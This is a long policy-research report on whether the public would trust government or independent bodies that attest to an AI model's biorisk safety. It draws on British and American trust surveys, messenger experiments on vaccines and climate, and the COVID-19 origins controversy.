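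Asked about the dispute between the government and Anthropic, 30% of respondents said they trusted the government more to determine whether the model was safe, 14% trusted Anthropic more, and 56% said they did not know enough to have an opinion. Among Republicans, 38% trusted the government more and 9% trusted Anthropic more. Almost everyone gave an opinion on unnamed third-party reviewers, but the published answers to that question include no "not sure" option, which explains part of the difference. Since the dispute was in the news at the time, people who had no opinion on it probably know even less about CAISI or METR.

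A body that few people know can still make a good first impression, and most Republicans and most Democrats still trust university scientists, who have employers and grants. Some of the support for independent experts should therefore remain once people learn who the experts are. Pollsters could measure how much by asking half a sample whether they would believe "independent experts" who had seen Larkfield's transcripts, and asking the other half the same question about a named group, with a sentence on who funds it and who gave it access.

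## Surveys of British trust in official scientists and AI testing

UK AISI belongs to the British government's science department, so its testers are both scientists and government employees, and they answer to a minister. Britons' trust in these groups varies widely. For its *Veracity Index 2025* (2025), Ipsos telephoned 1,022 adults in Great Britain in November 2025 and asked whether they generally trusted various kinds of people to tell the truth. Of those surveyed, 81% trusted scientists, 52% civil servants and 14% government ministers.

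These figures had hardly changed in a year. In Ipsos' *Veracity Index 2024* (2024), 79% trusted scientists and 15% trusted ministers. In 2023, when the Conservatives were still in power, 10% trusted ministers. A minister reading out an attestation would therefore start with little public trust, whichever party was in office. Ipsos (2025) found that Labour supporters were 19 points more likely than the average Briton to trust ministers, so only about a third of the governing party's own supporters trusted them.

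### A divide around one party

Supporters of Reform UK, Nigel Farage's right-wing populist party, differ from everyone else in how much they trust scientists and civil servants. The table shows the share of each party's supporters who trusted each group to tell the truth in the 2025 index.

| Party supported | Scientists | Civil servants | Police | Business leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 93% | 72% | 67% | 33% |
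| Liberal Democrats | 92% | 72% | 62% | 30% |
| Greens | 88% | 60% | 42% | 20% |
| Conservatives | 87% | 59% | 63% | 47% |
| Reform UK | 68% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| All adults | 81% | 52% | 51% | 31% |

The index does not cover the security services or technology companies. The nearest groups it covers are the police and business leaders, but they are only rough substitutes. For example, trust in the police fell by 11 points in a year, but trust in MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, may not have fallen with it.

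Reform supporters are less trusting in general, giving the 28 professions in the index an average score of 44%, compared with 52% for the whole sample. But their scores were 13 points below the national figure for scientists and 22 points below it for civil servants, so general distrust explains only part of the difference. Among Reform supporters, a government virologist might lose more trust by being a civil servant than she gains by being a scientist. Most civil servants are not scientists, though, so respondents may have been picturing someone quite different.

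Ipsos found a 25-point gap between Labour and Reform supporters in trust in scientists to tell the truth. Pew found a gap of the same size between Democrats and Republicans in October 2025, but it asked about scientists acting in the public's interest, so the match is partly luck. Still, Britons' views of scientists do appear to be related to party.

The British divide is also narrower because Reform supporters made up 27% of Ipsos's sample, whereas Republicans and people who lean Republican make up nearly half of American adults. Among Conservative and Reform supporters combined, 74% trusted scientists, compared with 91% of Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green supporters combined, a 17-point gap between right and left.

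Conservative supporters are the most interesting group for anyone choosing an attester because their party was in opposition. Americans have tended to lose faith in federal agencies when their party loses the White House, but Conservatives trusted civil servants about as much as the average Briton did, if not more. Their apparent seven-point lead could be due to chance, because Ipsos interviewed only 122 of them.

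But the Conservatives who remain may be unusually trusting because many of the distrustful ones have left for Reform. In that case distrust led people to choose Reform, and the party need not have taught it to them. If Reform won an election, supporters who had learned their distrust from the party might warm to government scientists, as Republicans warmed to the CDC under Trump. Those who were already distrustful might go on distrusting officials whoever was in charge.

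Other polling shows a wider gap between Conservative and Labour voters. YouGov's *Who do Britons trust to tell the truth* reports that Labour and Liberal Democrat voters trust academics and scientists most, Conservative voters fall in the middle, and Reform voters trust them least, which the other pollster also found.

### Honest, but not on our side

*Trust in scientists* (Duffy, Cohen and Morini, 2026) found that trust depends less on whether people see scientists as expert than on whether they feel scientists are "on the side of people like them". Reform supporters trust scientists less, and only 32% of them felt this, compared with 50% of Conservatives, 60% of Labour supporters and 71% of Greens, according to Times Higher Education's *Reform UK voters feel scientists are not ‘on their side’* (2026).

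If the Ipsos figure also holds for the Reform supporters in this survey, at least 36% of them think scientists tell the truth but are not on their side. These beliefs can be compatible. Times Higher Education's *Distrust in institutions doesn’t extend to science or universities* quotes a Reform voter who considered university politics "very left-leaning" but trusted researchers to be fair because "they don't have a reason to lie". In Lupia's terms, she disagreed with researchers about politics but saw no conflict of interest over the facts.

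Half of Reform supporters thought scientists were "in cahoots" with politicians and business, compared with 27% of the public, according to Research Agenda's *Data* (2026). *Britain talks trust in science* (Herrick, Tryl and Henderson, 2026) found that 32% of Reform voters thought scientific organisations had a left-wing bias. That perception may have some basis. The report sorts Britons into seven groups by their values, and 65% of the scientists it polled belonged to the two most left-leaning groups.

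Trust in scientists also varies with their subject. Times Higher Education reports that 84% of Green supporters and 19% of Reform supporters had high trust in climate scientists. No one has shown that AI biorisk divides the parties like this, but a body that vouched for claims about it could lose much of its Reform audience if voters came to see AI safety as a left-wing cause.

Wellcome, a foundation that funds medical research, paid for studies by Herrick and colleagues and by Duffy and colleagues. Its press release on the Herrick study described British trust in science as "relatively unpolarised" compared with some other countries. Five months later, Duffy and colleagues reported some of the same patterns of division as in the United States. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of question. Few people in any party reject science outright, but the parties differ widely on whose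 side scientists are on.

*Trust in Scientists and Their Role in Society Across 68 Countries* (Cologna et al., 2025) found that most people in most countries trusted scientists, and that Britain and the United States both scored above the international average. Right-leaning people were less trusting in North America and parts of Europe. In many other countries political orientation made no clear difference, and in some, left-leaning people trusted scientists less. The study asked about scientists in general, so a country could rank high even if half its people ignored its official health agency.

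### After COVID-19

The best British evidence on trust in official scientists comes from a long-running government survey. For *Public Attitudes to Science 2025* (2026), Ipsos questioned 5,281 UK adults between February and July 2025. It found that 69% trusted scientists working for the government to follow the rules and regulations that apply to them, down from 76% in 2019.

Gallup's rating of the CDC fell from 64% to 31% over the same period, a drop of 33 points, compared with seven points for trust in scientists to obey the rules. The two questions measure different things, since one is about an agency's performance and the other about its scientists' conduct, but the difference in wording is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

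Even the seven-point drop is open to doubt, because the 2019 survey used face-to-face interviews and the 2025 one was mostly online. People may be more polite about scientists when interviewed in person. However, this effect should have lowered the scores for every kind of scientist, and Ipsos found notable drops for only two. The other was scientists in private companies, whose score fell from 57% to 48%.

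Ipsos connects both drops with the pandemic. That is plausible for government scientists, whose advice led to schools and shops closing. It is less convincing for private companies, because trust in scientists at pharmaceutical companies, which made the vaccines, did not drop notably. Six years of other news could also have made people more suspicious of government and business.

Another comparison suggests a much bigger loss of trust. Herrick and colleagues found that 34% of Britons trusted science "a lot", compared with 63% in a survey in late 2020. But the earlier survey used landline telephones and took place during the pandemic, when many people had come to think better of scientists. For *Both trust in, and polarization of trust in, relevant sciences have increased*, Radrizzani, Fonseca and colleagues surveyed UK adults after the first vaccines arrived. They found that 33% said their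 trust in scientists had risen and 7% said it had fallen. People who had not trusted science beforehand were more likely to report a fall. Some of the later decline was therefore probably trust returning to its pre-pandemic level.

Britons' views of the pandemic are still correlated with their trust in science. The two least trusting of the seven groups in Herrick and colleagues were also the least likely to have had a COVID-19 vaccine. One of them, the "Sceptical Scrollers", makes up 10% of the population and looks online for alternatives to institutions it no longer believes. Even in that group, only 30% said they had little or no trust in science.

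None of these figures covers the chief medical officer or the chief scientific adviser, who stood beside ministers at televised briefings and whom the public would recognise far more readily than other government scientists. The two advisers may have lost more trust than their colleagues, or less. Herrick and colleagues find that science's association with politicians damaged some people's trust, and they advise scientists to be careful about speaking alongside politicians. UK AISI would therefore be wise to announce its own findings.

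### What working for the government costs

In the survey by Duffy and colleagues, 63% of people had high trust in scientists in general, rating it at least seven out of ten. The figure was 42% for scientists working in government and 34% for those working for private companies. Ipsos found the same order when it asked about trust in scientists to follow rules, with 87% trusting university scientists, 69% government scientists and 48% those at private companies other than drug makers.

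British scientists score about 20 points lower on trust when they work for the government, whichever survey one uses. In the Harvard poll, the gap between university scientists and the CDC was not much larger, at 28 points, but it was far wider among Democrats than among Republicans. The published British figures for government scientists are not split by party, but the ratings of civil servants suggest the gap would be widest among Reform supporters.

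Government scientists led company scientists in trust by eight points in one survey and 21 in the other. So if a British audience doubted Larkfield's summary, confirmation from a government institute should help, though confirmation from a university would probably help more.

The Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE), which lobbies for research, similarly found in focus groups that participants wanted researchers to speak about their work because they were the "experts", even though they might be biased. Participants were more divided about hearing from governments and politicians (CaSE, 2026).

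### Whom Britons want to check AI

Britons want firmer control of AI than they have now. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports on a survey of 3,513 UK residents run with the Alan Turing Institute. In that survey, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. In later polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, 89% supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*.

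Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) found that Britons' positions on both the left–right and libertarian–authoritarian scales shaped their attitudes to AI. But NatCen, the research organisation that carried out the Ada Lovelace and Turing survey, reports that support for AI laws was common across political orientations. American polls show much the same agreement on regulation.

These results show less about who should do the testing. The question about an "independent regulator" did not name a specific organisation, and neither did the American questions about "independent experts". UK AISI would not fit the description, because it is part of a government department and is not a regulator.

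These figures also don't show how many Britons have heard of UK AISI or would believe it. DSIT, the science department, could add a question about the institute to its annual survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, at little cost. Asking it every year would also show whether trust in the institute changes when the government changes.

Until a survey asks the public directly, the ratings of government scientists are the best guide, and they suggest that people would give UK AISI a fair hearing, with two reservations. The first is about funding. In the survey by Duffy and colleagues, some 46% of people agreed that scientists won't publish results their funders don't like, and only 16% disagreed. The government that funds UK AISI is "betting big on AI", in the words of Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, quoted by CIR Magazine. People who share this suspicion would believe UK AISI's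 warnings more readily than its assurances, much as Ben did with the Trade Office.

Perceived secrecy is the other weakness. In the same survey, 36% agreed that scientists intentionally keep their work secret and 27% disagreed. Herrick and colleagues found that being transparent and making findings accessible were, by a clear margin, the most effective ways for scientists to strengthen trust. An attester can be open about its procedures but not about the evidence itself.

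UK AISI can also admit what it doesn't know, although this carries some risk. Two-thirds of Britons told Herrick and colleagues that they would prefer clear advice to an account of the trade-offs. Clear advice led by 51 points among people who trust science, and by 23 points among those who trust it little or not at all. Admitting uncertainty about Larkfield's model would therefore disappoint many people who already trust scientists, and be better received by the people UK AISI would find hardest to convince.

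## Experiments on who is speaking and whether it changes belief

People can say in surveys whom they trust, but they are not always good at predicting what will persuade them. Experiments can test this directly by giving randomly chosen groups versions of the same news that differ in who speaks or what readers learn about the speaker. Most of these experiments concern vaccines, health care or climate change, so they are an imperfect guide to whom people would believe about Larkfield's model.

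### Politicians who contradict their own party

In the summer of 2009, opponents of President Barack Obama's health reform spread a false rumour that "death panels" of officials would decide who deserved medical care. A third of Americans still believed it a year later. *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (Berinsky, 2015) tested several corrections on 1,596 people in May 2010. Some read no story, some read only the rumour, and the rest read the rumour followed by a rebuttal from the American Medical Association and AARP, which represents older Americans. For some of those who read the rebuttal, the story ended with a politician who also rejected the rumour, either the Republican senator John Isakson or the Democratic congressman Earl Blumenauer.

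Of those who read Isakson's version, 58% rejected the rumour, compared with 50% of those who read nothing. The other two rebuttals did almost as well in the full sample. Among the 876 people who passed both attention checks, Isakson's version did best, although its lead over Blumenauer's could be due to chance.

Isakson's version worked best with Democrats as well as Republicans, even though Democrats should have responded most to Blumenauer if people simply followed their own side. The party groups were too small to give firm results, but the pattern is what one would expect if readers gave extra weight to a statement against the speaker's expected interest. Berinsky draws on Calvert's argument for biased advisers. Isakson was an imperfect test of it because he had helped draft the provisions behind the rumour and was partly defending his own work.

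Berinsky questioned 699 of the careful readers again about a week later. Rejection of the rumour had fallen by about 10 points among those who had read Isakson's version, and the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant. In a second experiment that autumn, with 1,000 people, the advantage of Isakson's correction had also faded after a month. Berinsky suspects that rebutting a rumour makes it more familiar, and that people later mistake familiarity for truth.

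Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs describe a similar experiment on climate change in The Monkey Cage's *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (2018). They recruited 1,338 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to read an article in which a Republican politician dismissed climate science. Most participants then read a correction from scientists, Democrats or Republicans, in nearly the same words each time. Among Republicans and independents, the Republican correction was the most effective. It moved opinion on how serious climate change is by up to 15% more than the scientists' correction did. Democrats also agreed more with the scientific consensus when a Republican defended it than when a Democrat did.

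These results should carry only moderate weight. Fewer than 100 Republicans read each version. In an earlier pilot with about 970 people, corrections from scientists did slightly better than corrections from Republicans across the whole sample, though the wording of the corrections also varied.

Chockalingam, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions*, tested corrections about COVID-19, climate change and vaccines, and found less evidence that the speaker matters. Citing a scientific consensus never worked better than a plain correction, and an endorsement from the reader's own party did not help. These results do not contradict the other two experiments, because a speaker can belong to the reader's party without saying anything surprising. For example, a Democrat sacrifices nothing by endorsing climate science.

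### Endorsing a vaccine

By 2021 Republicans were much less likely than Democrats to have had a COVID-19 vaccine, and several research teams tested whether Republican politicians could persuade them to get one. That spring, Sophia Pink and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans. Those who saw Republican politicians endorse the vaccine reported intentions to get it 5.7% higher than a comparison group did, and 7% higher than people who saw Democrats endorse it.

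Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, showed some of their 387 unvaccinated Trump voters a video of Trump recommending the vaccine. Those who watched it were 85% more likely than a control group to say yes rather than no when asked whether they meant to get vaccinated. An increase of that size would turn one yes for every four noes into nearly two. The effect is large, but its true size is very uncertain because the study had so few participants.

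*Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (Larsen, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) measured vaccinations instead of intentions. In October 2021 the researchers spent just under $100,000 on YouTube advertisements that showed Trump recommending the vaccine on Fox News. They randomly chose which counties would get the advertisements, which reached about 6 million people. The average county in the campaign recorded about 103 more vaccinations than expected, at a cost of roughly a dollar per additional vaccination.

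However, the trial did not establish that the advertisements worked. Its standard error was 79 vaccinations per county, so by the usual 95% standard the true effect could have been from a loss of about 50 vaccinations per county to a gain of about 260. Larsen and colleagues used a more lenient test, reasoning that the advertisements could only have helped, but the result still fell short of the 95% standard. The evidence was weaker still when they measured the share of people vaccinated and gave larger counties more weight.

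None of these vaccine studies can separate the effect of party loyalty from the effect of surprise. To Republicans, Trump was both the leader of their party and an unlikely advocate for the vaccine, because he had played down the pandemic. He also had some interest in praising the vaccine, since his administration had paid for much of its development.

A larger set of experiments found less encouraging results for politicians as messengers. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports ten experiments run between 2020 and 2022, with 85,191 responses. Some tested how an endorsement affected people's intention to get vaccinated, and others tested how CDC guidance affected their views on masks.

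| Message | When and among whom | Average effect | Did the parties respond differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump endorses a vaccine | October 2020, all adults | down 9.2 points | Yes: Democrats down, strong Republicans up |
| Anthony Fauci endorses a vaccine | October 2020, all adults | up 5.5 points | No clear difference |
| Biden endorses the vaccine | Spring 2021, unvaccinated adults | down 9.7 points | No clear difference |
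| Obama endorses the vaccine | Spring 2021, unvaccinated adults | down 10.9 points | No clear difference |
| CDC recommends masks only for the unvaccinated | June 2021, all adults | up 6.0 points | No |
| CDC recommends masks for everyone | September 2021, all adults | up 1.5 points | No |

In October 2020 Trump had an obvious interest in announcing a vaccine before the election. Someone who thought he would endorse a bad vaccine as readily as a good one should have learned nothing from his endorsement. But Democrats became less willing to get the vaccine, so many of them must have taken his endorsement as a sign that something was wrong with it. They resemble the listener who thought Calder was more likely to raise an alarm when there was no danger.

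Baxter-King and colleagues also tested vaccine endorsements from Trump and from Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, separately and together. Fauci's endorsement alone raised people's intentions to get vaccinated, and Trump's alone lowered them. When both endorsed the vaccine, the harm from Trump's endorsement disappeared, but the pair apparently did no better than Fauci alone. This result does not fit well with the idea that two bodies with opposite leanings are most persuasive when they agree, but it is not a fair test, because Fauci worked for Trump's administration and Trump was saying what people expected him to say. Isakson's statement alongside the American Medical Association's is a better example of a useful pairing.

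### The CDC as a speaker

The mask experiments matter most for Larkfield, because the CDC is a plausible attester. Baxter-King and colleagues asked about 31,000 people in June 2021 who should wear masks indoors. For a random half, they added the words "Following CDC recommendations" to the answer that only unvaccinated people needed to. This raised support for that answer from 24% to 30%, with a similar increase among Democrats and Republicans.

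This is surprising, because Republicans' opinion of the CDC had fallen sharply by then. If distrust made them treat its advice as Ben treated Calder's alarm, they should have responded to it much less than Democrats did.

One possible reason is that the CDC was relaxing its advice. Republicans who thought the agency too cautious would have had reason to take looser advice seriously, much as Ben would a reassurance from Calder. When the CDC went back to recommending masks for everyone in September, mentioning its advice raised support by only 1.5 points. But the parties again moved together, even though Republicans suspicious of the agency should have discounted the stricter advice more heavily. Support was also already at 68%, which left fewer people to persuade.

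A simpler explanation is that the added words made one answer look like the official one, and some people in both parties chose it without much thought. The question was also about what people should do, not whether something was true. Even so, the result is a reason not to read too much into trust ratings, since someone who tells a pollster that she distrusts the CDC may still be influenced by its advice.

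### What taking sides costs scientists

The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. In the summer of 2021, Floyd Zhang told a random half of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement, while the other half read about the journal's new visual design (*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, 2023).

News of the endorsement lowered Trump supporters' trust in *Nature* as a well-informed source by 0.85 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, a drop that size would move someone from the middle of the sample to around the 20th percentile. Their trust in its impartiality fell by 0.63 standard deviations. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and the endorsement did little or nothing to change opinions of either candidate.

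The loss also affected behaviour. While the Delta variant was spreading, Zhang offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who had not read about the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with 23% of those who had. Trump supporters who read about the endorsement also thought slightly less of American scientists in general, who had not endorsed anyone, though this effect was about a fifth as large as the effect on *Nature*.

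Zhang also tested whether people revised their opinion of *Nature* as a Bayesian would. Before mentioning the endorsement, Zhang asked respondents how likely it was that *Nature* had endorsed a candidate. Trump supporters who had thought it not at all likely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had happened. This fits the Bayesian model, in which surprising news changes a person's view more than old news does. But under that model, people who already knew about the endorsement should have lost no trust when they heard about it again, and they evidently lost some. A few may have learned only then which candidate *Nature* had chosen, though most Trump supporters could probably have guessed. Being reminded of a grievance also seems to reduce trust.

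Belief in the facts fell much less than trust in the journal. Zhang showed participants a statement from *Nature* that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement were about as likely to accept this as those who had not. Most of them had probably already heard the claim and made up their minds about it. An attester's statement about Larkfield's transcripts would be new, and readers would have little except their opinion of the attester to judge it by, so a loss of trust could reduce belief more.

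Scientists seem to lose less credibility by supporting a policy than by supporting a candidate. Zhang cites an experiment by Kotcher and colleagues in which a climate scientist who argued for particular policies lost little or no credibility. An attester could therefore probably recommend stricter safeguards for Larkfield's model without losing much credibility, at least while the parties have not fought over those safeguards.

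Individual scientists can also lose credibility by expressing political views. Eleonora Alabrese, Francesco Capozza and Prashant Garg showed invented profiles of academics with different political posts on social media to thousands of Americans. People found the politically neutral academics most credible, and the stronger an academic's posts, the less they believed the academic's research. The loss of credibility was largest among people with opposing views. An institute that plans to vouch for AI claims would therefore have reason to care about what its scientists post.

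Opponents can do similar damage to scientists who have stayed out of politics. Bolsen and Druckman, in *Partisanship, Politicization, and Climate Change*, tested messages saying that politics had distorted climate science. Among nearly all partisans, including Democrats, these messages weakened the effect of a statement about the scientific consensus. Even an attester that behaved impeccably could lose some influence if a prominent politician called its work political.

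### Whether a short message can restore trust

Gligorić, Van Kleef and Rutjens (2025), in *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA*, surveyed 7,800 Americans about their trust in scientists in 35 occupations, ranging from anthropology to atomic physics (CIDRAP, *US political conservatives have deep, unbudging suspicion of science, survey suggests*). Liberals trusted most of these scientists more than conservatives did, though the gap varied by occupation. The researchers then tested five short messages meant to raise conservatives' trust, each aimed at a possible reason for their distrust, but none worked.

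This null result is strong because the sample was large and the journal had reviewed the plan before the researchers collected their data, so they could not leave out the failures. Rutjens said in the University of Amsterdam's *Conservative Americans consistently distrust science* (2025) that raising trust would take "stronger interventions that make science truly personal".

Trust in scientific bodies can still change, however. In polls, trust in the CDC has moved by tens of points when its leadership or the president changed. A conservative who reads a paragraph about the virtues of science learns nothing new about who runs an agency or whose interests it serves. Larkfield's attester should therefore expect little from advertising its own integrity.

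Changing who the scientists are might help more. In *Representation in science and trust in scientists in the USA*, Druckman, Ognyanova and colleagues (2025) studied groups that have trusted scientists less for the past 50 years, including women, Black people, rural and religious Americans, and people with less education or money. Members of these groups thought scientists who shared their background were more benevolent and usually more honest. People from more trusting groups mostly did not mind who the scientists were. A review panel that included a virologist from a rural, religious family could therefore gain trust among some doubters without losing it elsewhere, if the public knew something about its members.

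Some evidence suggests that telling people about scientists raises trust in them. *Preregistration*, the plan for a trial of 20 ways to raise trust in climate scientists, describes an earlier study in which short biographies made scientists seem more trustworthy. It also mentions an infographic on how science works that raised trust slightly. The gains are small, but an attester could publish its reviewers' biographies at almost no cost.

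### Admitting doubt and keeping evidence secret

An honest attestation would often have to include some uncertainty. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including readers of the BBC News website. They gave people facts on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of how uncertain the figures were. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. It fell mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words, such as a warning that the true figure might be higher or lower, and less when it was given as a numerical range.

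So the attester could give its estimate of uplift as a numerical range and lose less trust than if it said only that the estimate was uncertain. But the national statistics in these experiments were unlikely to frighten anyone, and a range from "slightly harmful" to "very helpful to an attacker" may not seem like an answer to readers.

*The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists* (2025) reports five studies with 2,034 people. Describing a scientist as willing to admit mistakes and gaps in knowledge made readers trust the scientist more and believe the research more. Together with the British preference for clear advice, this suggests that the attester should state its conclusion plainly and then say what could change it.

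Secrecy is a separate problem from uncertainty, since readers told that evidence is uncertain still learn more than readers told that it must stay hidden. Mark Travers, Leaf Van Boven and Charles Judd published three experiments on secrecy in 2014, all about American foreign policy. Participants gave information more weight when they thought it was secret than when they thought it was public. They also rated a National Security Council document more highly if it appeared to be secret, and thought better of decisions that relied on secret information.

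If this holds for AI and biological weapons, withholding Larkfield's transcripts might make an official statement about them more persuasive. That would give the attester more influence but harm the public, because secrecy does not make a document more accurate. The claims about Iraq's weapons may have benefited from the same tendency to trust secret information.

Secrecy may not always help, though. Participants in these experiments could read the supposedly secret information, and nobody suggested to them that the government was hiding something for its own benefit. Larkfield's readers would see only a conclusion, and its critics could suggest a motive for the secrecy.

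### From vaccines and climate to AI

The speaker may matter more for an attestation than for an ordinary argument. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some readers that an AI had written the message and others that a human expert had. Nearly all of them believed the label, but it did not significantly affect how much the message changed their minds. These readers could judge the arguments for themselves, whereas an attestation about hidden transcripts offers few arguments to judge, so the result is probably a poor guide to how people would respond to Larkfield's attester.

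Some researchers have begun to vary the speaker in warnings about AI itself. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Meijuan Zhang, 2026) describes an April 2026 experiment in which 635 Chinese adults read about visible or invisible risks of AI from one of six sources, including scientists, governments, AI companies and an AI. With 12 combinations, about 53 people read each version, so only large differences between sources would show up clearly. The participants also do not live with competing political parties, which an American version would need to include.

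Other work on AI warnings has varied the subject instead of the speaker. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while human extinction had the least in every demographic group. A warning about biological weapons could therefore have more or less potential to mobilise people, depending on whether it describes a local outbreak or the end of humanity.

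Americans' views on AI are less partisan than their views on climate change or vaccines. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which uses surveys from 2022 and 2023, found that Republican and Democratic officials disagreed more about regulating AI than about what its effects would be. If the same is true of voters, an attester that reported only what Larkfield's transcripts showed would face less resistance than one that also called for a law.

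Less fixed opinions should be easier to change. Berinsky expected the corrections about death panels to have modest effects because people had already heard months of argument, and he thought new information would have moved them more. Few people have heard any argument about whether an AI model helps novices in the laboratory, so a credible first announcement could influence opinion more than a Republican senator did on climate change.

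But a statement can go against expected interest only if people know what to expect. A Republican who defends climate science surprises readers because they know where the party stands. The parties have no comparable line on whether AI helps people make viruses, so a warning from a Republican senator might sound like any other senator's warning. People have clearer expectations of the Trump administration, so a warning from its testers would surprise them more. If the parties take firm positions on AI biorisk, more speakers will be able to surprise the public, but more people will already have made up their minds.

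An announcement's initial effect may also fade. Most of these experiments measured opinion within minutes of a single message that no opponent had answered. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (2026) found that none of the messages it tested increased donations to environmental causes, although some were persuasive in other ways. Larkfield's attester would need people to remember its finding for months while the company, its rivals and politicians gave their own accounts of it.

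## The COVID-19 origins dispute as a test of official scientific credibility

The argument over where COVID-19 came from has lasted almost seven years, whereas few experiments follow opinion for longer than a month. It is also the closest real case to Larkfield's. A few virologists and officials told the public what the evidence showed, but the public could not see much of it because it was in Chinese hospitals and laboratories, classified files or the scientists' own messages. Some of these experts had a stake in the answer.

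There are two main explanations for the origin of COVID-19. One is natural spillover, in which the virus passed to people from an infected animal, perhaps at the Huanan market in Wuhan, which sold live mammals. The other is a laboratory accident, in which the virus infected a researcher in the same city, where the Wuhan Institute of Virology studied bat coronaviruses. Researchers could have collected the virus in the wild or altered it themselves, but people have often treated evidence against an altered virus as evidence against any accident.

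### The *Lancet* statement

Peter Daszak ran EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that searched for dangerous animal viruses and had funded and worked with the Wuhan institute for years. On 6 February 2020 he emailed his draft, *A Statement in support of the scientists, public health and medical professionals* (2020), to colleagues including Ralph Baric, a leading American coronavirus researcher who had also worked with the institute.

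*Statement in support of the scientists, public health professionals, and medical professionals* (2020) appeared in the medical journal *The Lancet* later that month with 27 signatures. It condemned "conspiracy theories suggesting that Covid-19 does not have a natural origin", and its signatories declared no competing interests.

U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group critical of this kind of virus research, later obtained emails about the statement through public records requests. Its article *EcoHealth Alliance orchestrated key scientists’ statement on “natural origin” of SARS-CoV-2* reports that Daszak wanted the statement to look like "simply a letter from leading scientists" and not the work of any one organisation. He also suggested that he and Baric leave their names off, but only Baric did. The journal added a fuller disclosure in June 2021 and removed Daszak from its task force on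 the virus's origins, according to Times Higher Education's *Under-fire Lancet admits conflict of interest on lab-leak letter* (2021).

The statement had a decent purpose, since rumours about bioweapons were spreading and Chinese scientists were facing abuse. But readers could reasonably take its 27 signatures as 27 separate judgements, when the signatories were endorsing Daszak's draft and had not inspected the Wuhan laboratories. Anyone who knew about Daszak's work there would have expected him to defend a natural origin whether or not it was true, and would have learned little when he did.

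### "Proximal Origin" and the private messages

On 1 February 2020 Anthony Fauci, who led NIH's infectious disease institute, joined a conference call with about a dozen scientists. Some of them thought features of the virus's genome might be signs of engineering. Fauci wrote in his diary that only two supported a natural origin and "the rest felt that deliberate insertion was possible", according to WNYC's *Rand Paul releases Anthony Fauci's pandemic-era diary notes*. In an entry from June 2021, he remembered the group as split about evenly.

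The next day Kristian Andersen, an immunologist at Scripps Research, told colleagues that "accidental escape is in fact highly likely" and that one part of the virus, the furin cleavage site, was "very hard to explain" (quoted in Pielke, *The Truth is Never Going to Come Out*). Andersen and four co-authors then published "The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2" in *Nature Medicine* on 17 March. They wrote, "We do not believe that any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible" (quoted in U.S. Right to Know, *Visual timeline*).

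Scientists should change their minds when the evidence changes. Andersen has said that he and his co-authors seriously considered a laboratory leak, and that "significant new data, extensive analyses, and many discussions" led them to their conclusion. But they would have needed very strong evidence to move that far in six weeks. If "highly likely" meant an 80% chance of an accident and "not plausible" meant 5%, the new evidence would have had to be 76 times as probable under a natural origin as under an accident.

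The published evidence was not that strong. "The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2" cited pangolin viruses that resembled the new virus in the region it uses to attach to human cells. This was a good reason to think nobody had designed that region, but it was much weaker evidence against an accident with a virus collected in the wild. In messages from April 2020, a month after publication, Andersen was still not fully convinced that laboratory cultures had played no part.

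Critics have suggested two motives for the gap. The Intercept (2023) reports that Andersen worried colleagues would brand him a "crackpot" while he had a grant application pending at NIH. He told Congress that outside experts had scored the application in November 2019, before the pandemic. According to The Nation, the authors had also privately discussed the diplomatic consequences of accusing China. Neither point proves that they wrote something they believed was false, and the messages are compatible with a real but incomplete change of mind.

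House Republicans drew a harsher conclusion, arguing that the authors privately thought a lab escape likely while they worked on a paper that said the opposite, as The Intercept reported. They alleged a cover-up in the title of their July 2023 hearing, *Investigating the Proximal Origin of a Cover-Up* (2023), before any witness had testified there.

Officials then presented the paper as independent support. At a White House briefing in April 2020, Fauci cited it as a study by evolutionary virologists without mentioning that he had taken part in the call that led to it. Listeners who treated Fauci and the study's scientists as separate sources were counting some of the same evidence twice.

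### NIH's money and the meaning of "gain of function"

NIH began funding EcoHealth's research on bat coronaviruses in 2014, and about $600,000 of that went to the Wuhan institute. The most bitter part of the dispute was whether this work counted as gain-of-function research. Broadly, the term covers any experiment that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Federal rules used a much narrower category, which from 2017 covered work expected to enhance pathogens that were already likely to spread widely and cause severe disease in people.

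In one EcoHealth experiment, researchers in Wuhan combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. Some mice infected with a combined virus became sicker than those infected with the original one. NIH told Congress in October 2021 that EcoHealth had violated the terms of its grant by not reporting this result promptly. EcoHealth disputed this. NIH also said that the viruses in the experiment were too genetically different from the pandemic virus to have become it.

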